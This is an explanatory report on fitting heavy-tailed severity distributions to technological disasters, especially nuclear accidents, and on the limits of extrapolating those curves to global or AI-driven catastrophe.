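# Heavy-tailed severity distributions of technological disasters and extrapolation to global catastrophe

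## Severity distributions and the argument from past disasters

Technological disasters are accidents in systems that people build and operate, such as dams, mines, chemical plants, reactors and aircraft. In many records of these disasters, one or two events account for most of the deaths. For example, twelve hydropower accidents outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, killed five or more people each between 1970 and 2008. Hirschberg (2016), in *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector*, puts their combined death toll at 30,007. About 26,000 of those people died when the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China failed in August 1975, according to the official count, which The World of Chinese's *Dam in Distress* (2019) calls an underestimate. The twelve accidents killed an average of 2,500 people each, but the average drops to roughly 400 without the two dam failures.

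Statisticians fit curves to such records to estimate how often events larger than any yet seen will occur. Some writers have extended the method to events that would kill most of humanity, and recently to catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI). Whether this extrapolation works depends on what the curves measure and what other information is needed for a forecast.

### Severity, tails and exponents

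A severity distribution gives the share of events at each level of harm, given that an event has happened. Harm can be measured in deaths, money lost or radiation released. The survival function gives the share of events at or above a given size. Many papers call it the exceedance curve or the complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF). Suppose a country has recorded 1,000 industrial accidents that each killed at least ten people, and 100 of them killed at least 100. The survival function for these accidents is 0.1 at 100 deaths.

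Suppose one in ten accidents that kill at least 10 people kills at least 100. The share that kills at least 1,000 then depends on the shape of the distribution. In an exponential distribution, the share falls by the same factor for every fixed number of extra deaths. It falls tenfold over the 90 deaths between 10 and 100, so it falls tenfold eleven times over the 990 deaths between 10 and 1,000, and one in 100 billion of these accidents kills at least 1,000. In a power law, or Pareto distribution, the share falls by the same factor each time the death toll is multiplied by a fixed amount. It falls tenfold between 10 and 100 deaths and tenfold again between 100 and 1,000, so one in 100 of these accidents kills at least 1,000. The two distributions match at 10 and 100 deaths but differ by a factor of a billion at 1,000.

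A severity distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, so very large events are never negligible. The power law is the best-known example. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman contrasts such quantities with human height. The tallest adult on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

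For a power law the survival function is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−α), for x at or above x_min.

Here x_min is the threshold size above which the analyst fits the curve, and α is the tail exponent. In the imaginary accident record, the threshold is 10 deaths and α is 1. Analysts need a threshold because small events often go unreported or follow some other curve. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a forum post that counts wars, famines, epidemics and similar disasters, finds an exponent of about 1 for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population. Extending that curve down to 0.1% of the population predicts 0.2 events a year, but the historical count is 0.08. According to the post, the gap may arise because reports of smaller disasters are missing or because the true curve is not a power law.

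The exponent does most of the work in any extrapolation:

| Tail exponent α | An event 10 times larger is | An event 1,000 times larger is | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times rarer | 1,000,000 times rarer | twice the threshold |
| 1 | 10 times rarer | 1,000 times rarer | infinite |
| 0.5 | about 3 times rarer | about 32 times rarer | infinite |

Some published exponents describe the probability density and others the survival function. The density falls one power faster, so Newman's remark that most natural power laws have density exponents between 2 and 3 means that α, the survival exponent, is usually between 1 and 2. Anyone who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of ten about how much rarer an event ten times larger is.

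Some averages in the table are infinite because larger events, though rarer, contribute at least as much total harm as smaller ones. If events are sorted into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band below, then each step up multiplies the harm per event by ten and divides the number of events by 10^α. At α = 2, each band contributes a tenth as much harm as the one below it, so the total is finite. At α = 1, every band contributes the same amount, and because there is no largest band, the total grows without limit. At α = 0.5, each band contributes about three times as much as the one below. Restated in terms of α, the general rule in *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) is that the average is finite only when α is above 1, and the variance only when α is above 2. The 80–20 rule, by which a fifth of the cases hold four fifths of the total, corresponds to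 an α of about 1.16. Some works, including *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), reserve the term "heavy tail" for exponents below 2, where the variance is infinite.

Any actual record has a finite average, but if the tail exponent is 1 or less, that average does not converge as the record grows, and it jumps whenever a new largest event is added.

Real harm also has a maximum, called the cut-off. A dam failure cannot kill more people than live in the path of the flood, and no event can kill more than the eight billion people alive. The cut-off makes the true average finite, but that average depends heavily on where the cut-off lies. For example, with α = 0.5 and a threshold of one death, the average event kills 199 people if the cut-off is 10,000 deaths and about 179,000 if it is eight billion. Both figures count any event that would exceed the cut-off as if it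 had stopped there. About 99% of the larger average comes from events that kill more than a million people.

### From a curve to a forecast

A severity distribution cannot yield a forecast by itself, since it takes for granted that an event has occurred. The forecaster also needs a rate, meaning the number of events above the threshold per year. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, and each has the same chance of being large, then the large ones also arrive independently, at a rate equal to the product of the two numbers. Over t years the expected number of events of size x or more is rate × t × P(X ≥ x), and the chance of at least one is

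1 − exp(−rate × t × P(X ≥ x)).

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economics paper, derives the same expression for the chance that at least one incident involving an AI agent disrupts a software service that many firms rely on.

Since 1500, disasters that killed at least 1% of humanity have occurred about 0.02 times a year. With α = 1, a tenth of them should kill at least 10%, which gives a rate of 0.002 a year. The return period, the average time between events of at least that size, is therefore 500 years. Over 25 years the formula gives a probability of 4.9%, which the post rounds to 5%. Because the return period is an average, such an event is not certain to occur within 500 years; the chance of at least one is only 63%.

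Small differences in the exponent α affect the result of this calculation more than almost anything else. For an industry that has two accidents a year that kill ten or more people, the probability of at least one accident killing 10,000 or more people in the next fifty years is 0.01% if α is 2, about 10% if α is 1, and 96% if α is 0.5.

The rate and severity distribution of disasters can also change independently. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) examined 99 costly nuclear incidents and accidents and found that their rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl in 1986, with no statistically significant change in the tail, whose exponent α was near 0.7. Operators seem to have become better at preventing events but not at stopping them from growing. A lower rate makes events of every size rarer by the same proportion,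 whereas a higher exponent reduces the frequency of the largest events most. Raising α from 0.7 to 1 would make an event a thousand times the threshold about 8 times rarer, and an event a million times the threshold about 63 times rarer.

For a new technology, the severity distribution is harder to obtain than the frequency of events. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out the frequency-and-severity model for advanced AI and notes that it works only if someone can specify how losses are distributed once an event has happened. The paper's simplest illustration uses an exponential distribution, which simplifies the algebra but almost rules out the very large losses that motivate the analysis.

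### The argument in three premises

Together, these pieces form an argument from the accident record to a numerical estimate for a civilisation-scale AI event, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently disables civilisation.

1. Technological disasters have heavy tails, and statisticians can measure their exponents.
2. The fitted curve continues past the largest recorded event, up to global scale.
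3. AI events come from the same population as those disasters, and occur at a known rate.

Therefore the curve gives a probability for a civilisation-scale AI event.

Premise 1 supplies the formula's α, at least over the observed sizes. Premise 2 allows the forecaster to set x at 800 million deaths, which is a tenth of the world's population and about 31,000 times the official toll of the 1975 dam failures. Between that toll and 800 million deaths, the survival function falls by a factor of 175 if α is 0.5, 31,000 if α is 1, and almost a billion if α is 2. An error in α that hardly matters within the record therefore greatly changes the estimated probability of such a disaster, as does any bend in the curve beyond the record.

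Premise 3 lets the forecaster apply the result to AI by treating past disasters as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a new one. *The curve of AI death*, a forum post, explicitly uses the power law of plagues, financial crises and armed conflicts as a strong starting assumption about deaths from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects this step. It accepts extrapolation from small to large asteroid impacts, where astronomers have thousands of observations and the system is purely physical. But it argues that accidents with mass deaths provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

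People have used extrapolation of this kind to argue that a risk is too large to ignore. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. They assumed one attack a year, calculated that 14 attacks in a million would kill more than five billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those attacks would cause extinction, which gives an annual risk of 1.4 in a million. They call the method naive and the figure a rough order of magnitude, but it is enough to support their argument that work against the worst biological risks can be good value for money.

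Others have used fitted tails to argue that a risk is tiny. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's power law for wars implies a 3 in 10,000 chance that a given war kills at least eight billion people. *Can a war cause human extinction once again not on priors* argues that this figure is far too high. A companion post, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, fits Pareto distributions to only the far right tail of the conflict death data and finds an "astronomically low" annual probability of extinction. In a reply to the first post, a respondent who had earlier made a higher estimate conceded that his estimate was too high, but he thought the new figure was so small that something must have gone wrong.

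In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) fitted several curves to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths. Normal and lognormal curves gave an annual probability of zero, while Pareto curves gave between 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The highest estimate came from counting people repressed as well as people killed. None of the fits passed a statistical test, and Freitas-Groff considers this reference class uninformative about extinction. He draws on a wider set of reference classes, including the extinctions that followed the spread of humans, to conclude that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging, a demand that one act on a tiny chance of an enormous stake.

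### A weaker claim

One can accept the weaker claim that past harm does not bound future harm without accepting the three premises. This claim requires only a heavy tail and a cut-off well beyond the largest event so far, not a measured exponent, a curve that holds all the way to global scale, or a rate.

If events all come from one distribution, the next event after n others has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest yet, whatever the distribution's shape. The shape determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. With a power law, the chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one is 1% at α = 2, 10% at α = 1 and 32% at α = 0.5. Under the exponential curve for the imaginary accident record, a new largest event exceeds the previous largest by 39 deaths on average, however large the previous one was.

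Heavy-tailed losses matter to insurers even if they never estimate the odds of a global disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the largest losses are growing, and warns that the loss distribution could become heavy-tailed. In that case, a single loss can exceed all of an insurer's others combined, and selling more policies no longer spreads the risk. The paper presents this as a possibility to guard against, which is about as much as the weaker claim supports.

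A record without disasters gives only limited reassurance. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts it in AI's favour that no earlier technology has caused a disaster on the scale it studies. This is evidence about the rate, because a century without such a disaster would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above three per century. But the same century would be unsurprising if such disasters happened on average once every two or three hundred years.

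*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to an assumption that it reports finding on all sides of the AI debate, that if bad events have happened before, one that is orders of magnitude worse must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. The arithmetic supports this objection. Even under a heavy tail with an exponent of 2, an event a thousand times larger than the record is a million times rarer.

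## How a heavy tail is fitted and told apart from its rivals

The argument's first premise is that the tail exponents of disasters can be measured. The usual procedure comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007). The analyst chooses a threshold, estimates the tail exponent α from the events above it, tests whether a power law could plausibly have produced them, and checks whether another distribution fits equally well.

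### Estimating the exponent

Suppose the analyst already knows the threshold. The method of maximum likelihood picks the α under which the observed events would have been most probable. For a power law this gives

α = n / Σ ln(x / threshold),

where n is the number of events at or above the threshold and the sum runs over their sizes x. In other words, α is one divided by the average logarithm of the sizes, measured in multiples of the threshold. Statisticians also call this the Hill estimator. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about α/√n.

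In an invented example, six accidents killed 12, 15, 20, 40, 100 and 600 people, and the threshold is 10. The natural logarithms of the death tolls divided by the threshold add up to 9.06, so α is 6/9.06, or 0.66. The fitted curve then gives each accident above the threshold about a 1 in 100 chance of killing at least 10,000 people. Removing the largest accident lowers the sum to 4.97, raises α to 1.0, and cuts the chance tenfold, to about 1 in 1,000. The estimate is imprecise even with all six accidents. Its standard error is 0.27, and moving α by that much in either direction gives a chance anywhere from 1 in 15 to 1 in 630.

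With few events, the formula also gives estimates that are too high on average, by a factor of n/(n − 1), which makes the tail look thinner than it is. The average overestimate is 20% with six events and 2% with fifty. Clauset and colleagues suggest fifty events as a rough minimum.

The formula assumes a continuous quantity, but death tolls are whole numbers. Subtracting one half from the threshold largely corrects for this. In the six-accident example the correction only lowers α from 0.66 to 0.64, but it matters a great deal at low thresholds. When Clauset and colleagues applied the uncorrected formula to 10,000 simulated whole numbers with a threshold of 1 and a true α of 1.5, it gave an estimate of 3.46.

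The formula returns an exponent for any data. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the estimate depends on the data only through their geometric mean. Six accidents that each killed 45 people would also give an α of 0.66, although they look nothing like a power law.

### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the fit includes events that follow some other curve, and if it is too high, good data are discarded. Setting it too low is usually worse. In simulations with a true threshold of 100, Clauset and colleagues found that the error in the estimate of α grew quickly as the assumed threshold fell below 100, but only slowly as it rose above 100.

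Their automatic rule fits α at each possible threshold and finds the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, measured as a difference in cumulative shares. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, and the rule selects the threshold that makes it smallest. For the six accidents with a threshold of 10, the fitted curve implies that 37% of accidents kill 20 people or fewer. The actual share is 50%, and no other gap is larger, so the KS distance is 13 percentage points.

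The rule needs a lot of data. In a deliberately hard test, Clauset and colleagues got good thresholds only with about 1,000 or more events in the tail, which few disaster records contain. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) argues that the rule tends to set the threshold too low, so that α reflects the slope near the threshold rather than in the true tail. Very large samples do not always fix this. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) tested three families of synthetic data with 10,000 or 100,000 points each, and the uncorrected Hill estimate typically missed the true exponent by 0.23 to 0.46.

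Fitting a power law to only the largest insurance losses, rather than to all of them, can greatly change the exponent. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings*, fitted one to the upper tail of US catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004 and got an α of 0.97. An earlier Pareto fit to all the losses from 1990 to 1999 had given about twice that. A loss 100 times larger is 87 times rarer under the first exponent and about 7,500 times rarer under the second. The choice of which losses to fit also determines whether Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake look like outliers, so the result of any outlier test depends on it.

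The bootstrap can carry this uncertainty into the result by drawing many new samples from the observed events and repeating the whole fit on each. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this for 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the September 11, 2001 attack on New York and estimated how likely at least one attack of that size had been. With the threshold fixed at 10 deaths, α was 1.4 and the probability was 30%, with a 90% interval from 20% to 41%. When they estimated the threshold separately for each sample, about 15% of the fits had a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths and a heavier tail, with an α near 1.2. The interval widened to 18% to 67%.

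### Testing the fit

To test the fit, the analyst simulates many records from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the KS distance between each record and its fit. The p-value is the share of simulated records with a larger KS distance than the real record. Refitting is essential because the real record's distance is also measured from a curve fitted to its own data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less.

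A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with a power law, and a small sample rarely rules one out. The six accidents pass the test easily, since six draws from a true power law usually miss their own best fit by more than 13 percentage points. In simulations, even samples of 100 from a lognormal or an exponential distribution typically passed. Larger samples make a poor fit easier to detect. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that earlier writers had linked to power laws, and rejected the power law for seven, including earthquakes and wildfires.

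### Rival curves

Several other curves can look like a power law over the range of a typical disaster record.

| Curve | Definition | Far tail |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | The logarithm of the size follows a bell curve | Heavy, but falls faster than any power law |
| Stretched exponential | The survival function falls as exp(−λx^β), with β below 1 | Heavy, but falls faster than any power law |
| Generalised Pareto | The survival function above a threshold u is (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) | Power law with α = 1/ξ if ξ is positive; exponential if ξ is 0; a finite maximum if ξ is negative |
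| Truncated power law | A power law multiplied by exp(−x/c) | Decays exponentially |
| Inverse Gaussian | The density is proportional to x^(−3/2) exp(−λ(x − m)²/(2m²x)), where m is the mean | Decays exponentially |

Some papers use "truncated power law" for a curve that stops dead at a maximum size. Neither version has a heavy tail.

The inverse Gaussian causes more confusion because some applied papers call it heavy-tailed. It can be very skewed, and if λ is small compared with the mean, its density falls over a wide middle range almost exactly like that of a power law with α = 0.5. Beyond that range, the exponential factor makes very large events practically impossible.

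Spada and Burgherr (2020), in *Comparative Risk Assessment for Fossil Energy Chains Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, compared how well six curves fit death tolls from coal, oil and gas accidents, divided into twelve groups by fuel, region and period. The inverse Gaussian received the most weight in ten groups and the lognormal in the other two. The generalised Pareto received a weight of zero, to two decimal places, in all twelve. But the score behind these weights adds up how well a curve fits every accident, and most accidents are small, so a curve can receive the most weight by fitting accidents with a handful of deaths and still be wrong about those with thousands.

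The standard way to compare two curves is a likelihood ratio test. For each event, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability under the first curve and subtracts the logarithm under the second, then adds up the differences. A positive total favours the first curve. Vuong's test then compares the total with the scatter of the individual differences to check whether its sign could be due to chance.

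The data from the six accidents are about 31 times as probable under the best-fitting power law as under the best-fitting exponential. But Vuong's test gives a p-value of 0.14, above the usual limit of 0.1, so we cannot rule out the exponential. The chance that an accident kills 10,000 people is 1 in 100 under the power law and less than 1 in 10^35 under the exponential.

Real records may not distinguish a power law from its rivals. Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. Only 59 were above the chosen threshold, and the estimated α was 1.3 ± 0.3. The power law passed its goodness-of-fit test, but the likelihood ratios did not rule out the lognormal, the stretched exponential or the plain exponential. Of the 24 data sets in the study, only the frequencies of words in English text gave the power law clear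 support over every rival.

The lognormal is the hardest rival to exclude because its density on logarithmic axes is a parabola, and a short stretch of a wide parabola is almost straight, like the line of a power law. The next table compares three curves for accidents that kill at least ten people, chosen so that a tenth of the accidents kill at least 100. The truncated curve is the same power law with its survival function multiplied by an exponential factor that becomes significant at around 10,000 deaths.

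| Deaths, at least | Power law, α = 1 | Lognormal | Truncated power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 110 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | about 1 in 10^48 |

A record of 100 accidents should contain 1.0 event with at least 1,000 deaths under the power law, 0.8 under the lognormal and 0.9 under the truncated curve. No test could detect differences this small. At a million deaths, the power law and the lognormal differ by a factor of 11 and the truncated curve has dropped to practically zero, but the events that would separate the curves have not happened yet.

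The terrorism record shows the early part of this divergence. The power law, the stretched exponential and the lognormal all fit acceptably above 10 deaths. Clauset and Woodard found that they give an attack a chance of 2.7, 1.6 and 0.9 in 100,000, respectively, of killing at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. The next largest attack killed about 500, so the curves differ threefold at a toll five or six times larger. Over the whole period, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as New York's was 30%, 19% or 11%. Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether that attack was a statistical anomaly, and all three curves imply that it was not. Their agreement would be less reassuring for an estimate at death tolls hundreds of times larger.

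### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Many papers skip these tests. They plot the data on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line, and report R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Mauro, Diehl and colleagues (2018) did this in *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* with 902,160 nonfatal injuries in US private industry in 2015, which official statistics group by days of work lost. They fitted the line to six points, from 1 to 25.5 days, and got an R² of 0.977.

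They concluded that workplace accidents follow a power law, and that this points to self-organised criticality, a theory in which a system drifts into a state where small disturbances can set off avalanches of any size. They also inferred that minor and severe accidents have a common cause, and that employers must therefore reduce minor accidents to prevent severe ones.

The fit cannot support this conclusion. Mauro and colleagues left out the last group in the statistics, 31 days or more, because it has no midpoint. That group is the tail, and it holds 258,330 injuries, 29% of the total. Their slope of 1.014 is a density exponent, so α is about 0.01. A power law with that exponent and no upper limit would put about 95% of the injuries in the group they left out. The survival function computed from their table also curves, with its slope steepening from 0.22 between 1 and 2 days to 0.52 between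 21 and 31 days.

A straight-line fit can have a high R² even when the distribution isn't a power law. A line fitted to the lognormal in the table above, at each power of ten from 10 to a million deaths, has an R² of 0.996, even though the lognormal ends up a factor of 11 below the power law it resembles. A low R² would be evidence against a power law, but it rarely occurs.

The slope of the line is also unreliable. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a power law with an α of 1.5 and fitted lines to their histograms. The lines gave values of α between 0.2 and 0.5, which makes the tail much too heavy, and the error estimates did not reveal the problem. Lines fitted to the survival function gave better values, between 1.4 and 1.6. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen also found that graphical fits were biased, and they recommended maximum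 likelihood.

Even if a power law is well tested, we cannot infer its cause from the fit. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (2015) discusses how such statistics can also arise in systems that are not at a critical point. Accident investigators have to determine whether minor and severe accidents share causes, because this cannot be inferred from the shape of a histogram.

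### Faults in the data

All these methods assume that the record is complete above the threshold and that its events come from one unchanging distribution, but both assumptions often fail for disaster records.

Small accidents are the most likely to go unreported, and their absence makes the tail look heavier. If the accidents with 12 and 15 deaths were missing from the six-accident example and the threshold stayed at 10, α would fall from 0.66 to 0.47, and the chance of 10,000 deaths would rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 26. Raising the threshold to 20, above the gap in the record, would bring α back up to 0.70 but leave only four events.

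Mixing different kinds of event can have the opposite effect. If 90% of accidents come from a process with an α of 2 and 10% from one with an α of 0.7, the formula gives a combined α of about 1.7 in a large record. That implies that 9 accidents in a million exceed 1,000 times the threshold, but the true number is about 800 in a million, nearly all from the smaller group. A good fit to most of the events can therefore hide the group that produces the largest accidents.

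The terrorism data contain something like this mixture. Clauset and Woodard found an α of 0.93 for international attacks, which make up only 12% of the record, compared with 1.4 for the whole record. Populations can also change over time. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, an analysis of nuclear accidents, the median cost fell to less than a third of its former level after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, while the tail became extremely heavy, so a single curve fitted to both periods would describe neither.

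Exposure, meaning the people and property in harm's way, has its own distribution. *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (Jo and Ko, 2018) models storms with power-law path lengths crossing a landscape where property values also follow a power law. Unless both tails are extremely heavy, the damage distribution has the heavier of the two. A heavy tail in deaths may therefore come more from the concentration of people in cities than from the hazard itself.

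Exposure also grows. If population growth doubled the deaths in every accident, α would stay the same, but the number of accidents above a fixed threshold would rise by a factor of 2^α. An analyst could mistake this increase for a decline in safety. Inflation similarly raises the number of accidents above a fixed dollar threshold. Janczura and Weron adjusted their losses for inflation, but their data included only events above $5 million in the prices of the day, so smaller real losses qualified in later years.

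Disputed death tolls have a limited effect on α because the formula uses their logarithms. Doubling the largest toll in the six-accident example, from 600 to 1,200, lowers α from 0.66 to 0.61. In a record of fifty events with an α of 1, a tenfold increase in the largest toll lowers α only to 0.96. The average toll is far more sensitive to such changes. Rounding matters most near the threshold, where a toll of 9 reported as "about 10" adds an event to the sample. Clusters of tolls at round numbers also create steps in the data, which can make a true power law fail the KS test.

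### What extreme value theory guarantees

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its central theorems concerns the amounts by which events exceed a threshold. For almost every standard distribution, these excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Analysts can therefore model the tail without also modelling ordinary accidents, which is why hydrologists and insurers use the theorem widely.

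The generalised Pareto has a power-law tail only if its shape parameter ξ is positive. For the lognormal, the stretched exponential, the inverse Gaussian and the exponentially truncated power law, ξ tends to zero. The sign of ξ has to be estimated from the data, so the difficulty of telling rival curves apart remains.

The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold must be, and some distributions approach their limiting form very slowly. The lognormal in the table above behaves like a power law with an α of 1.0 between 10 and 100 deaths and 1.4 between 100,000 and a million, and its local exponent rises without limit. An analyst who fitted a generalised Pareto to a few hundred accidents from this distribution would probably find a positive ξ and then overestimate the chance of much larger accidents.

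Clauset and colleagues left open whether their procedure could be proved to work. Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data* that the procedure's estimate of α converges on the true value as the record grows. Earlier theory did not cover the procedure because the KS rule makes the number of events in the fit random. The proof assumes that the tail is regularly varying, which means a power law multiplied by a factor that changes ever more slowly, so it cannot show that a given record has such a tail. It also gives little assurance about an estimate from fifty accidents, because it concerns ever-larger samples.

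Harm has a maximum, so ξ cannot stay positive all the way to the end of any real severity distribution. If a power law stops abruptly at a cut-off, the excesses close to that point follow a generalised Pareto with ξ equal to −1, which is uniform up to the cut-off. A positive estimate of ξ therefore describes the sizes that the record covers and perhaps somewhat larger ones. The theorem also assumes that larger events come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A mechanism that operates only in the largest accidents would break that assumption without leaving any trace in the smaller ones.

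## Nuclear accidents: the compiled datasets and their fitted tails

Researchers fitting severity distributions to nuclear accidents had to compile the records themselves, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, published no historical database of rated accidents. Most of the events they found killed nobody, so they measured severity mainly in dollars. All their fitted distributions have very heavy tails, but their lists differ in the events included and the cost assigned to each.

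### The datasets

Most of the early work builds on a list compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. The version he posted on Daily Kos, a US political website, soon after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 covers 99 accidents between 1952 and 2010. Each was an unintended event at a civilian nuclear plant or elsewhere in the fuel cycle, such as a uranium mill, that killed at least one person or caused more than $50,000 of property damage. Sovacool also required a published source. These low thresholds mean the list includes ordinary workplace accidents, such as the death of a maintenance worker who fell in a Swedish turbine hall. The costs, in 2006 dollars, cover property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims. Sovacool listed deaths separately.

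Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, used a version of the dataset with 102 accidents through 2011 and a first estimate of $28 billion for Fukushima. They fitted their model only to the 61 accidents that cost more than $20 million. More than half of the smaller losses came from the United States, which suggested to them that reporting below that level was fairly arbitrary.

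Sovacool then joined Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich to write *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2015 preprint that became a 2017 journal article. For the preprint, they searched English-language newspapers, press releases, reports and utility filings, and found 174 events from 1946 to 2014. They expressed each event's total harm in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a companion to the journal article, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) count 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. They warn that the preprint used a different dataset and method. The later counts don't quite agree either, since the journal article's abstract compares the two costliest accidents with 173 others, for a total of 175.

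Wheatley and Sornette later helped build a new database at ETH Zurich with Wolfgang Kröger, a specialist in reactor safety. They selected events for their importance to safety rather than their cost. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version with 870 events at civilian facilities, more than 90% of them with official sources. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* (Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the database after it had grown to 1,250 events.

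The 2018 paper is the most direct criticism of the earlier lists, although two of its authors helped write *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. It describes Sovacool's data as much lower in quality, and calls it "improper and misleading" to count core damage at experimental and weapons facilities together with accidents at commercial plants. Sovacool's 99 events include the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, a site the paper gives as an example of a weapons facility. The preprint's fourth costliest event, at $8.2 billion, was a 1957 accident at Rocky Flats, an American nuclear weapons plant. Hakner (2016) lists the fifteen costliest events in the revised data in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, a University of Sussex news article, and the Rocky Flats accident is not among them.

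### The fitted exponents

| Fit | Events used | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Sovacool's list of 99 | about 0.7 |
| Hofert and Wüthrich, losses above $20 million | 61 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Hofert and Wüthrich, largest losses only | 19 | 0.79 ± 0.19 |
| *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (preprint), losses above $20 million after 1980 | 59 | 0.55 |
| *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (preprint), largest losses after 1980 | 5 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

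The journal article gives exponents of 0.5 to 0.6. All of these exponents are below 1, which implies an infinite average loss. Hofert and Wüthrich therefore conclude that no finite premium could pay for unlimited insurance against nuclear accidents.

The small differences between the estimates matter for large accidents, though most are within the sampling error. An accident a thousand times larger is about 50 times rarer with Hofert and Wüthrich's lower exponent and about 230 times rarer with their higher one. They also fitted a straight line to the logarithmic plot, which gave 0.64 with a misleadingly small standard error of 0.008, a tenth of the standard error from maximum likelihood on the same 61 losses.

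A single power law fits the whole record badly. An appendix to the preprint fits one to all losses above $20 million since 1946 and finds an α of 0.43. A lognormal, which has one extra parameter, made the same data about 150 times as probable and passed its goodness-of-fit tests. Two power laws joined at $800 million also passed these tests, with an α of 0.27 below the join and 0.87 above it.

Wheatley and his co-authors took this as a sign that the distribution had changed over time and based their forecasts on events after 1980. For that period, α stays between 0.5 and 0.6 whether the threshold is $20 million or $1 billion, as it would under a power law. They do not report a test against the lognormal for these years, but with only 59 events, such a test would have had little chance of distinguishing the two distributions.

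### The dispute over Three Mile Island

The papers differ on whether the tail has changed. Sornette and colleagues compared three periods, divided by the Three Mile Island accident and by Chernobyl, and found no significant change. Three years later the preprint, which shares an author with that paper, reported a lower median cost but a heavier tail after Three Mile Island. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median loss was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the two samples gave a p-value of 0.015. The same test showed no change after Chernobyl.

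Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Sovacool's list of 99 events has only nine that cost $20 million or more before Three Mile Island, with a median cost of $67 million, and a large change could go undetected in a sample that small. The preprint has 44 such events before 1980. Several of the costliest come from the 1950s and from sites such as Sellafield in England, for which Sovacool's list has at most one event each from that decade.

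The evidence for fewer moderate accidents is stronger than the evidence for a heavier tail. The test compares the whole distribution above $20 million, so the shift in the median alone may explain the low p-value. No accident before 1980 cost as much as the $32 billion the preprint gives for Chernobyl. But if the curve fitted to the later years had also applied before 1980, each costly event would have had a 1.7% chance of reaching that size, and there would have been about a 46% chance that none of 44 such events did.

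Reporting habits may also explain part of the shift. The preprint suggests that after Three Mile Island the industry both improved its safety and reported more small events. Hofert and Wüthrich also noticed that American reports were unusually frequent in the years after 1979 and suspected an overreaction to the accident. If more events of $30 million or $50 million entered the record, the median would fall even if the reactors had not changed.

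### Return periods

The published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* puts the rate of accidents that cost more than $20 million at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. Hofert and Wüthrich's estimate is almost the same, at 0.0029. The article combines its rate with the severity curve to estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years. These estimates don't account for any safety improvements since Fukushima.

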